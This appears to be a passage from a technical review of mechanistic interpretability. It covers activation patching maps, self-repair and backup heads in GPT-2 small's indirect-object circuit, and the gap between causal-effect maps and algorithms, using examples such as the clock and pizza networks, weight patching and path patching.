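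GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Measuring every pair on 1,000 prompts takes about ten million runs, which is feasible for a model this small. Measuring every subset on one prompt would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years at a billion runs per second.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues first noticed the problem in 2022, while checking the IOI circuit. They ablated all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now copying the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. They guessed that the backups formed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so makes it more tolerant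 of damage.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one attention layer at a time and measured each later layer's direct contribution, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the network's top answer. (The paper calls this a direct effect, but it isn't the direct effect defined earlier, which bypasses the site.) In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. For ablations at middle layers, the changes downstream restored about 70% of the lost logit.

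Some of that recovery came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. So a network can appear to repair itself without any other component taking over what the ablated one did.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

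Part of this compensation comes from the final normalisation. Ablating a head often shortens the vector in the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Suppose a head contributes 1 to the right answer's logit of 10, and ablating it scales up the rest by 2%. The logit falls to 9 × 1.02 = 9.18, so the measured loss is 0.82 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they advise against treating the figure as precise.

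They also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on other text when nothing is ablated. These heads copied names in IOI sentences too when they were fed the residual stream that the name movers normally read. "Backup" may therefore describe how a head behaves on one task rather than a specialised kind of head.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured repair in newer models (Pythia, OPT and Llama) and found the same kinds of response. In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, while the activity of copy-suppression heads fell towards zero. These heads lower the logits of tokens that earlier heads have copied, so they had less and less to suppress.

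Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly undo each other even without an intervention. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). When the researchers removed a layer's contribution, the next layer could switch from opposing that contribution to supplying part of it. GPT-2 and Phi models lack the ordinary opposition between layers, so GPT-2 small, the source of most evidence on backup heads, may be a poor guide to how newer networks respond to a patch. However, the removal experiment measured the directions of vectors, not the model's answer, and the researchers caution that the compensation may be unrelated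 to the ordinary opposition.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. A backup that stays inactive until another component fails is not strictly overdetermination, but in either case an important component can show no effect on a noising map.

### What each ranking of the IOI heads hides

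Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows some of the heads in the IOI circuit, with their ranks among all 144 heads in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) |
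| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L10H0 | name mover | 0.821 (3rd) | 0.378 (10th) |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4th) | 0.113 (20th) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 (5th) |
| L4H11 | previous-token | 0.001 (62nd) | 0.451 (7th) |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | −1.249 (144th) |

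Noising, which corrupts a component in a clean run, hides name movers, the heads that write the right name to the output. Denoising L9H9, which means restoring it in a corrupted run, recovers 2.575 logits, but noising it loses only 0.294. Denoising L9H6 also helps, but noising it slightly improves the answer, so a researcher with only the noising map would group this name mover with the heads that work against the right answer. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

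Denoising hides the heads that help the name movers pick a name. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads (previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next position) rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted sentence has no repeated name for these heads to detect. That probably isn't the only reason, because a patched-in state already carries the clean sentence's signal about the repetition. The corrupted sentence also doesn't contain "Mary", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy even if the restored signal reaches them.

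The two negative name movers are at or near the bottom of both rankings, but how much harm they do depends on other heads. Corrupting L8H6 halves the harm, changing the noising effect of L10H7 from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41. When all three name movers are corrupted, L10H7 helps instead, with an effect of +0.27. All these figures are averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

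### Why ablating 26 heads does more damage than ablating all 144

The noising effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all 26 together, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they corrupted all 144 heads. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, corrupting all 144 lowered the logit difference less than corrupting the 26 did.

The 3.68 figure is the total effect. Both sentences end with the same token, and only attention heads can bring information about the names to that position, so corrupting every head gives the same output as running the corrupted sentence. That sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so their logits should be close on average. Corrupting only the circuit lowers the logit difference by about one logit more than corrupting every head, because the other 118 heads still respond to the clean sentence and now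 favour the wrong name.

The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52:

4.75 (circuit) + 1.44 (other heads) − 2.52 (cross-interaction) ≈ 3.68

Corrupting the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. Whether these heads help or harm therefore depends on the state of the circuit. A common test of a circuit ablates everything outside it and checks how much of the behaviour survives. This test would show the drop of 1.44 but not the reversal, because it leaves the circuit intact.

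### Backup heads that don't respond to the loss

If a head takes over when the name movers fail, its effect should grow when the name movers are corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this for all eight supposed backup heads.

| Backup head | Noising effect, name movers intact | Change once the name movers are corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.260 |
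| L10H6 | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| L10H1 | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H10 | +0.113 | −0.015 |

L10H1, L9H0 and L10H10 hardly change, although they are three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues found most similar to name movers. Wang and colleagues chose heads by their influence after the ablation, not by how much that influence had grown, so a head that had copied names all along could qualify.

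L9H0 cannot respond to changes in the name movers, because two of them are in its own layer, the third is in the next, and a head receives input only from earlier layers. L10H1 and L10H10 could respond to the two name movers in layer 9. Wang and colleagues measured only a head's direct effect on the output, while the later study also included its effects through later layers. One of these two heads might therefore copy the name more strongly while later layers cancel the increase.

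The single-component interactions were misleading here. All three heads have negative interactions, as a redundant component would. But each interaction compares a head's effect in two runs that differ everywhere else, and it can't be used to identify which other component is responsible. L10H2, which does respond to the loss of the name movers, has a smaller interaction (−0.07) than any of the three.

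### Searching over groups of heads

One response to these problems is to search for groups directly. Wang and colleagues did this to test whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full network, and checked whether the two still performed alike. A circuit that omits a backup should do worse than the full network once the main component is gone. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample. Removing random subsets or whole functional groups produced small performance gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's average logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

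*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in circuits built from "and", "or" and additive combinations, each patching direction finds components that the other misses. Using both directions therefore makes the search easier, but it is still not enough for the networks in the opening example, where the single-site maps are blank in both directions.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, select attention heads jointly. Their prompts contain 200 letters, each B or C, and the metric compares the logits of two possible next words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They look for the heads in Pythia-410M that change the model's preference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

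They first ranked all 384 heads by an estimate of their direct contribution to this change and kept 192. Patching those one at a time reduced the pool to 48. They then built a set of up to 12 heads from this pool, at each step adding the head that most improved the score of the whole set. The score averages how much of the change disappears when they set the heads' outputs to zero and how closely they can reproduce it by patching in average outputs from the other letter count. Building a set of 12 this way requires testing 510 sets, while testing every possible set of 12 would require about 70 billion tests.

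The order of the letters made a large difference. A single head accounted for 91% of the change when all the Bs came first, while 12 heads accounted for 66% when all the Cs came first. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer accounted for 2% to 7%. The jointly selected sets also scored 0.02 to 0.17 higher, on a scale with a maximum of 2, than sets of equal size chosen by ranking heads individually. That advantage is modest, and the search was optimising this same score.

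The better evidence comes from a task that wasn't used to choose the heads. The model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other, with 77.2% accuracy. Ablating eight heads chosen only on letter prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. Ablating heads chosen on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points. The heads from the letter prompts clearly matter for the new task, but they may only help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the evidence.

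The method is also only partly a joint search, because its first two steps judge heads individually. Two heads that compensate for each other could both be dropped before the third step begins. The third step, a greedy search, may also miss the best set. Guarantees for greedy search typically assume that adding a member never lowers the score, but between 17% and 31% of the additions that Li, Khargonekar and Shen examined did lower it. In pools of eight heads, where they could check every combination, the greedy choice fell short of the best by at most 0.043 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They have no such check for the pool of 48.

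### Using interactions as clues to a component's role

The other response is to use the interactions as evidence, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend. Most of the IOI heads show one of two patterns. Some have a larger denoising than noising effect, which suggests that other components do some of the same work. Others have a clear noising effect but little denoising effect, which suggests that they depend on other components. The negative name movers have negative effects under both denoising and noising.

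Cross-interactions between heads can distinguish cases that single-component interactions do not. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive single-component interactions, but induction heads always have negative cross-interactions with S-inhibition heads, while negative name movers always have positive ones. The negative values, as low as −0.503 for L8H6 and L5H5, are expected when one head passes information to the other, because disrupting either head breaks the chain. An earlier study of the Greater-Than task described the early MLP layers mostly as a chain, but the positive cross-interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 suggests that their functions partly overlap.

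Published labels for these signs conflict. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, compared ablating attention heads and MLP neurons separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper interprets this as redundancy, though it describes the result as a single unreplicated measurement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret the same sign as serial dependency. That would explain the AlphaMed result at least as well, because if either part could do the job alone, the joint effect should be larger than the sum. Reporting the two separate effects along with the joint effect lets readers interpret the result without relying on a label.

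The clues also depend on what is patched in and on the choice of prompts. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analysed all 45 pairs of heads in a ten-head version of the IOI circuit, replacing head outputs with averages. It describes L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 as nearly invisible to single-head patching. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in states from individual corrupted prompts and found all three among the top 12 by noising. With swapped names, where the two average maps nearly agree, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising.

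The IOI heads are an unusually easy case because Wang and colleagues had already worked out their roles through group ablations and other experiments, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check whether the interactions matched known functions. They had no comparable group experiments for the Greater-Than MLPs, so it remains a hypothesis that MLP1 and MLP2 overlap in what they do.

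## Why is a map of causal effects not the algorithm?

Even if a researcher measured every cell of the map exactly, in both directions, in a network whose components don't interact, the map would give only one number per site for each pair of inputs. An algorithm specifies what each site computes, from which inputs and in what order, and several algorithms can produce the same numbers.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain the difference between a causal-effect map and an algorithm with three levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. Their example is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it follows a procedure, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out that procedure. A causal-effect map belongs to the implementation level because it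 shows which parts the result depends on.

### Two networks with the same map

The two networks below both compute whether exactly one of two inputs, x1 and x2, is 1. Each has two hidden units, H1 and H2, which are the sites to patch.

| | H1 | H2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network I | x1 and x2 | x1 or x2 | H2 − H1 |
| Network II | x1 and not x2 | x2 and not x1 | H1 + H2 |

Network I checks whether at least one input is 1 and subtracts the case where both are. Network II detects each of the two acceptable cases separately and adds the results.

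Suppose the clean input is (0, 1) and the corrupted input is (0, 0). In both networks, H1 is 0 on either input, while H2 is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Denoising H1 replaces a 0 with a 0, so the output stays at 0. Denoising H2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Noising H1 also changes nothing, and noising H2 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both networks' maps therefore show an effect of 0 at H1 and 1 at H2, whether the experimenter denoises or noises. Recording the units' states on these two inputs wouldn't distinguish the networks either, because the states are the same in both.

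Other pairs of inputs can distinguish the networks. The total effect is 1 in every row of this table, and noising and denoising always give the same result.

| Clean and corrupted inputs | Network I: H1, H2 | Network II: H1, H2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

A researcher who ran only the contrasts in the top and bottom rows would have used all four possible inputs and still found identical maps. Covering every input therefore doesn't guarantee that an experiment can distinguish the rival algorithms. The experiment has to include a pair of inputs on which they predict different effects.

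One well-chosen contrast may be enough to choose between two specific proposed algorithms, but a researcher without specific candidates needs many more. The output of these networks is a sum, so a unit's effect for any pair of inputs is the difference between its contributions on the two. Comparing (0, 0) with each of the other three inputs therefore gives every remaining effect by subtraction. With n binary inputs, this approach takes 2ⁿ − 1 contrasts, which is 3 for two inputs and 1,048,575 for twenty. A language model accepts far more sentences than anyone could compare, and its output isn't a simple sum.

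Even the full set of contrasts wouldn't reveal how a unit computes its output. H1 in Network I could multiply x1 by x2, take the smaller of the two, or check whether their sum exceeds 1.5. These operations give the same output whenever each input is 0 or 1. If both inputs were 0.5, they would give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.

### Clock and pizza

The best-known trained counterpart to these networks comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues. They trained small transformers on modular addition with 59 numbers, which wrap around as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Many of the networks learned to represent each number as a point on a circle, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used the circle in two different ways.

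In the clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is. Adding angles requires multiplying their coordinates, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. An earlier team had found this algorithm in a standard transformer, where attention can multiply them.

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at 15°, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. But some midpoints are closer to the centre than others, and the closer the midpoint is, the lower the network's score for the right answer.

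| Inputs | Right answer | Clock score for it | Pizza score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

For a gap of d hours, the pizza score is |cos(15° × d)|. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

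A coarse patching map couldn't distinguish the two algorithms. If two inputs differ only in the first number, patching that number's embedding transfers the whole effect in either kind of network. Patching the state at the output position after the attention layer does too, because the information has no other route to the output in a one-layer transformer. A map of individual neurons would show more differences, but it would also differ between two pizza networks trained separately.

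Zhong and colleagues instead tested predictions specific to each algorithm. Under the pizza algorithm, the score for the right answer should depend on the gap between the inputs. They calculated how much the scores varied among input pairs with the same gap, relative to their variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means that the gap explains nearly all the variation. The algorithms also differ in their gradients. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two points that represent the inputs, so the same small change to either point should have the same effect. A clock network multiplies the coordinates of one point by those of the other, so the two effects generally differ.

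| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Trainable attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Variation left after accounting for the gap | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99.4% | 33.4% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. As the strength of trainable attention varied between the two designs, the networks switched fairly abruptly from one pattern to the other.

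McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they treat both as versions of one procedure that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the neurons tied to each circle narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several circles leaves only one.

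Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the neurons tied to one circle in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They found the same shape across hundreds of newly trained networks.

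Their own measurements still show differences between the two designs. On the gradient measure, the statistical distance between the two groups of networks was 0.775, which the paper labels a very strong difference, although the groups overlapped. Some neurons in the trainable-attention networks also contained a term that depends on a + b, as multiplication would produce. The original claim of two unrelated algorithms now looks too strong, but the networks aren't interchangeable. Whether they run one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail an algorithm has to include. The terminology is also unsettled. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still describes clock and pizza as alternative algorithms, though it cites the work that unifies them.

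This dispute took two and a half years to develop, even though the networks had only one layer and the researchers could inspect every weight and activation. A map of causal effects contains much less information than the full set of weights and activations.

### The same computation in different places

Maps can also differ between networks that perform the same computation. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. Activation patching showed that in each network only one attention layer carried the effect, layer 1 in 31 networks and layer 2 in the other 14.

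The networks read groups of three symbols, in random order. One symbol, the "parent", is positive or negative, and each of the other two, its "children", matches that value with a fixed probability. When the network has read one or both children but not the parent, it has to infer the parent's value. If the probability is 0.8, one positive child makes a positive parent four times as likely as a negative one. Two positive children raise the odds to 16 to 1, and two children that disagree leave the odds even. On a logarithmic scale, a second child doubles the evidence if it agrees with the first and cancels it if it disagrees.

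Mohammadpour and Franke found that the active attention layer roughly averages the vectors of the symbols seen so far. Two children that disagree therefore correctly cancel. Two that agree should provide twice the evidence of one, but their average is no stronger than one child alone. Most of the doubling comes from the final normalisation. The average of two different symbols is a shorter vector, so normalisation scales it up, along with the evidence it contains. This amplification was too weak for some combinations withheld from training.

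They report this mechanism for all 45 networks, but the evidence is more detailed for some steps than for others. In every network, the state after the active attention layer was almost exactly a sum of one term per symbol. When the two groups were analyzed separately, the active attention layer contributed most to the growth in evidence in both. Most of the other measurements pool the 45 networks, so they could hide differences in the smaller group. Still, a reader who compared one map from each group would see the bright cells in different layers and might wrongly infer two algorithms.

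### Removing transistors one at a time

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a similar experiment on a machine that engineers already understood. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

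| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

This is a complete ablation map with 10,530 cells. The simulation is deterministic, so the map has no sampling error, and the researchers ran every intervention rather than estimating its effect. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it happens to need the function that is now broken. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

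The processor's real algorithm is a cycle of fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, and carrying it out by changing the processor's own stored values or the memory. None of these steps appears in the table or in the list of transistors behind it. Someone who already knew the design could use the list to check which transistors belong to the adder, but it would be hard to discover from the list alone that the chip has an adder.

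The experiment is cruder than most activation patching. It removes a transistor rather than swapping in its state from a matched input, and its metric, whether the game starts, is very coarse. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results might have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Matched prompts serve a similar purpose in a language model by making the measured difference more specific, but it is still a difference in outcome.

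### Causal relevance and causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the network's behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. In the example with inputs (0, 1) and (0, 0), H2 is equally relevant in both networks, but it computes "at least one input is 1" in Network I and "only x2 is 1" in Network II.

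Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song. When researchers permanently destroyed the region, the birds recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the initial effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. Self-repair creates a similar difficulty in language models.

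To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend first stating which operation it is supposed to perform, then working out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay about the same. For example, if H2 computes "at least one input is 1", its state should stay the same when the input changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but if it computes "only x2 is 1", its state should change from 1 to 0.

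You can know every component's role without knowing how the components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a part of the mouse brain that prepares movements and has a copy in each hemisphere. Recordings show preparatory activity in both copies, but they can't establish whether the copies work independently, back each other up, or need each other. When researchers briefly silenced one copy, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time for the movement. This suggests that either copy can sustain the preparation and restore it in the other.

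The paper offers principles with examples from other people's work, but it doesn't test whether following them leads to better explanations. Its distinction is still useful for reading published claims. A bright cell in the map supports the claim that a head matters for the task, but the claim that the head compares the two names needs an experiment in which comparing would give a different result from, say, copying.

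### Where information flows and where it is stored

A map of fact recall shows which activations can carry a change in the input through to the answer. People often read such maps, usually Meng and colleagues' map of GPT-2 XL, as showing where a network stores its facts. Meng and colleagues also planted new facts by rewriting a middle layer's weights, but this is weaker support for that reading than it may seem. If an early layer retrieves "Seattle" and a later layer passes it on, rewriting either layer can change the answer. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing doesn't necessarily predict the best layer to edit, and Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, takes this result as a warning for other kinds of localisation. The result doesn't refute the effects on the map, because editing experiments measure something different, namely which weights can produce a new answer when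 rewritten.

The same distinction applies to what a network learns during fine-tuning, as two tiny networks show. In the base network, component U passes on its input x unchanged, V copies U's output, and the network outputs V's value. Fine-tuning changes only U, which now doubles its input. With x = 1, the base network outputs 1 and the fine-tuned network outputs 2.

| What the experimenter copies into the base network | Output |
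|---|---|
| U's activation from the fine-tuned network | 2 |
| V's activation from the fine-tuned network | 2 |
| U's weights from the fine-tuned network | 2 |
| V's weights from the fine-tuned network | 1 |

Copying V's activation fully restores the new behaviour, even though fine-tuning did not change V's weights. Only the experiment on weights identifies U as the component that fine-tuning changed.

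In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both experiments on pairs of language models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They first found a direction in the residual stream that represents an instruction, such as answering in capital letters. They then copied either activations or weights from the tuned model into the base model, one component at a time, and measured how much of the difference between the two models along this direction each copy recovered.

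On the capital-letters task in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified MLP neurons in early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues interpret the neurons as a source of the instruction signal and the heads as places where the signal comes together before moving on. As evidence, they traced the 20 highest-ranked heads back to the neurons that supply them. On this task, an average of 51% of the traced neurons were also on the weight-patching list, and the average over six tasks was 35%.

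Weight patching has limits too. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copied only two of the four sets of weights, because some heads share the other two. Their method would miss any learning in the omitted weights, which may partly explain why neurons ranked above attention heads. They also chose the six tasks because the instruction direction worked well on them. Copying one component's weights, like copying one activation, can miss a change that works only together with changes elsewhere.

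Asiaee tested whether an activation map shows where to train a model. He fine-tuned Pythia-410M separately on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and biomedical questions. He then patched activations from each fine-tuned model into the original model while it processed the same text. The map covered 408 components (384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers), and the metric was the gain in the log-probability of the reference answer. Five components recovered 93% of the gain on the multiple-choice questions, 103% on the biomedical questions and 34% on the maths problems.

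Much of this gain came from the stop marker at the end of the reference answer, which has little to do with knowledge of the subject. The marker accounted for 89% of the gain on the multiple-choice questions and about 60% on the biomedical ones. So a handful of components may mostly have encoded when to end a short answer.

Asiaee then trained small adapters, which add a limited number of trainable weights to a frozen model. Some adapters went into layers chosen using the map, some into randomly chosen layers, and others across all layers. Every comparison used the same number of trainable weights. The table shows the average error on test questions, where lower is better.

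| Location of the adapter | Maths | Multiple choice | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers chosen from the map | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random layers | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| All layers | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On maths, training the layers chosen using the map worked less well than training random ones. On the other two tasks it worked slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. This was not an entirely fair test of the map, because Asiaee chose the layers using only the scores of attention heads, although MLP layers were among the highest-ranked components. A selection based on the whole map might do better. So far, patching a few components has recovered most of the gain on two tasks but has not identified clearly better layers to train.

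### What a map can rule out

A map of causal effects can rule out many algorithms but can't narrow them down to one. Any proposal about what each site computes also predicts the effect of patching each site, so if those predictions don't match the map, some part of the proposal must be wrong.

Suppose each hidden unit can compute any yes-or-no function of the two inputs, and the output adds or subtracts the units, plus a constant if necessary. If we count a unit and its negation as the same, there are six ways for H1 and H2 to detect exactly one 1. The last three columns show the effects of H1 and H2 for three clean inputs, each with (0, 0) as the corrupted input.

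| H1 contributes | H2 contributes | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minus "both" (Network I) | "at least one" | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| "only x1" (Network II) | "only x2" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| nothing | "exactly one" | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| "at least one" | minus "both" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| "only x2" | "only x1" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| "exactly one" | nothing | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

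A single map for (0, 1), with effects of 0 and 1, rules out half of the list. If the map for (1, 0) has the same effects, it also rules out Network II. Comparing (1, 1) with (0, 0) then distinguishes the remaining two networks. The total effect in that comparison is zero, so normalised scores would be undefined and the researcher has to use raw effects.

We can use the invented IOI grid from earlier in the same way. Suppose the information about the second "John" stays at that token until layer 8, and later attention heads then move it to the end of the sentence. Patching the second "John" after layer 8 should then restore the whole effect, and patching the final "to" at that depth should restore none. The scores were 0.20 for "John" and 0.75 for "to", so even without knowing how any head works, we can conclude that most of the information moved earlier.

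Mohammadpour and Franke's experiments provide an example from trained networks. Patching the inactive attention layer recovered almost nothing, and patching both layers together recovered no more than patching the active layer alone. For the distinction they tested, these results count strongly against the hypothesis that the networks gather evidence in two stages, with each layer contributing part of the result. The joint patch also rules out a contribution that appears only when both layers act together.

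A map of causal effects can rule out a proposed algorithm only if the proposal assigns its variables to particular sites. The proposal "the network checks whether exactly one input is 1" predicts the output but doesn't predict any cell in the table, so all six rows are consistent with it.

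## How do researchers get from a map to an algorithm?

To test an algorithm against a map, researchers need to assign each of the algorithm's variables to a site. They can start from the map and build the algorithm by working out what each important component does. Or they can write the algorithm first and then search the network for its variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

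For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues started from the components. They concluded that GPT-2 small does the following:

1. It finds the names in the sentence.
2. It discards any name that occurs twice.
3. It outputs the name that is left.

These steps follow from the task, so anyone could have written them down without examining the network. The hard part was finding out which attention heads carry them out and what information those heads pass to one another.

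### Path patching follows one connection

Patching a head's output changes what every later component reads from it, so the result doesn't show which of them used it. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to change only what one head, the sender, passes to a chosen receiver. They ran the network on an IOI sentence and took replacement states from a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats there, so the sentence has no right answer. The procedure takes four runs:

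1. Run the network on the three-name sentence and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the IOI sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the IOI sentence again, with the sender's output replaced and all other heads held at their saved values. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Save the input that would now reach the receiver.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the one from run 3. Everything after the receiver recomputes, and the experimenter reads the logit difference.

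Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route through them. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" connection may pass through an MLP. If the logit difference barely changes, the result is evidence against the hypothesis that the receiver needs what the sender writes about the names. But this is a noising experiment, so a connection the model uses can also show no effect if it has a backup.

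The three-name sentences also supplied the averages for ablations. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averages over IOI sentences would have preserved that information. A head that signals the repetition could then have seemed unimportant.

### From connections to steps

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer. Patching heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 lowered the logit difference most when the receiver was the final state of the residual stream. This identified heads that write to the answer, but didn't show what they write. Their attention patterns suggested what that was, because the heads attended mostly to the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit.

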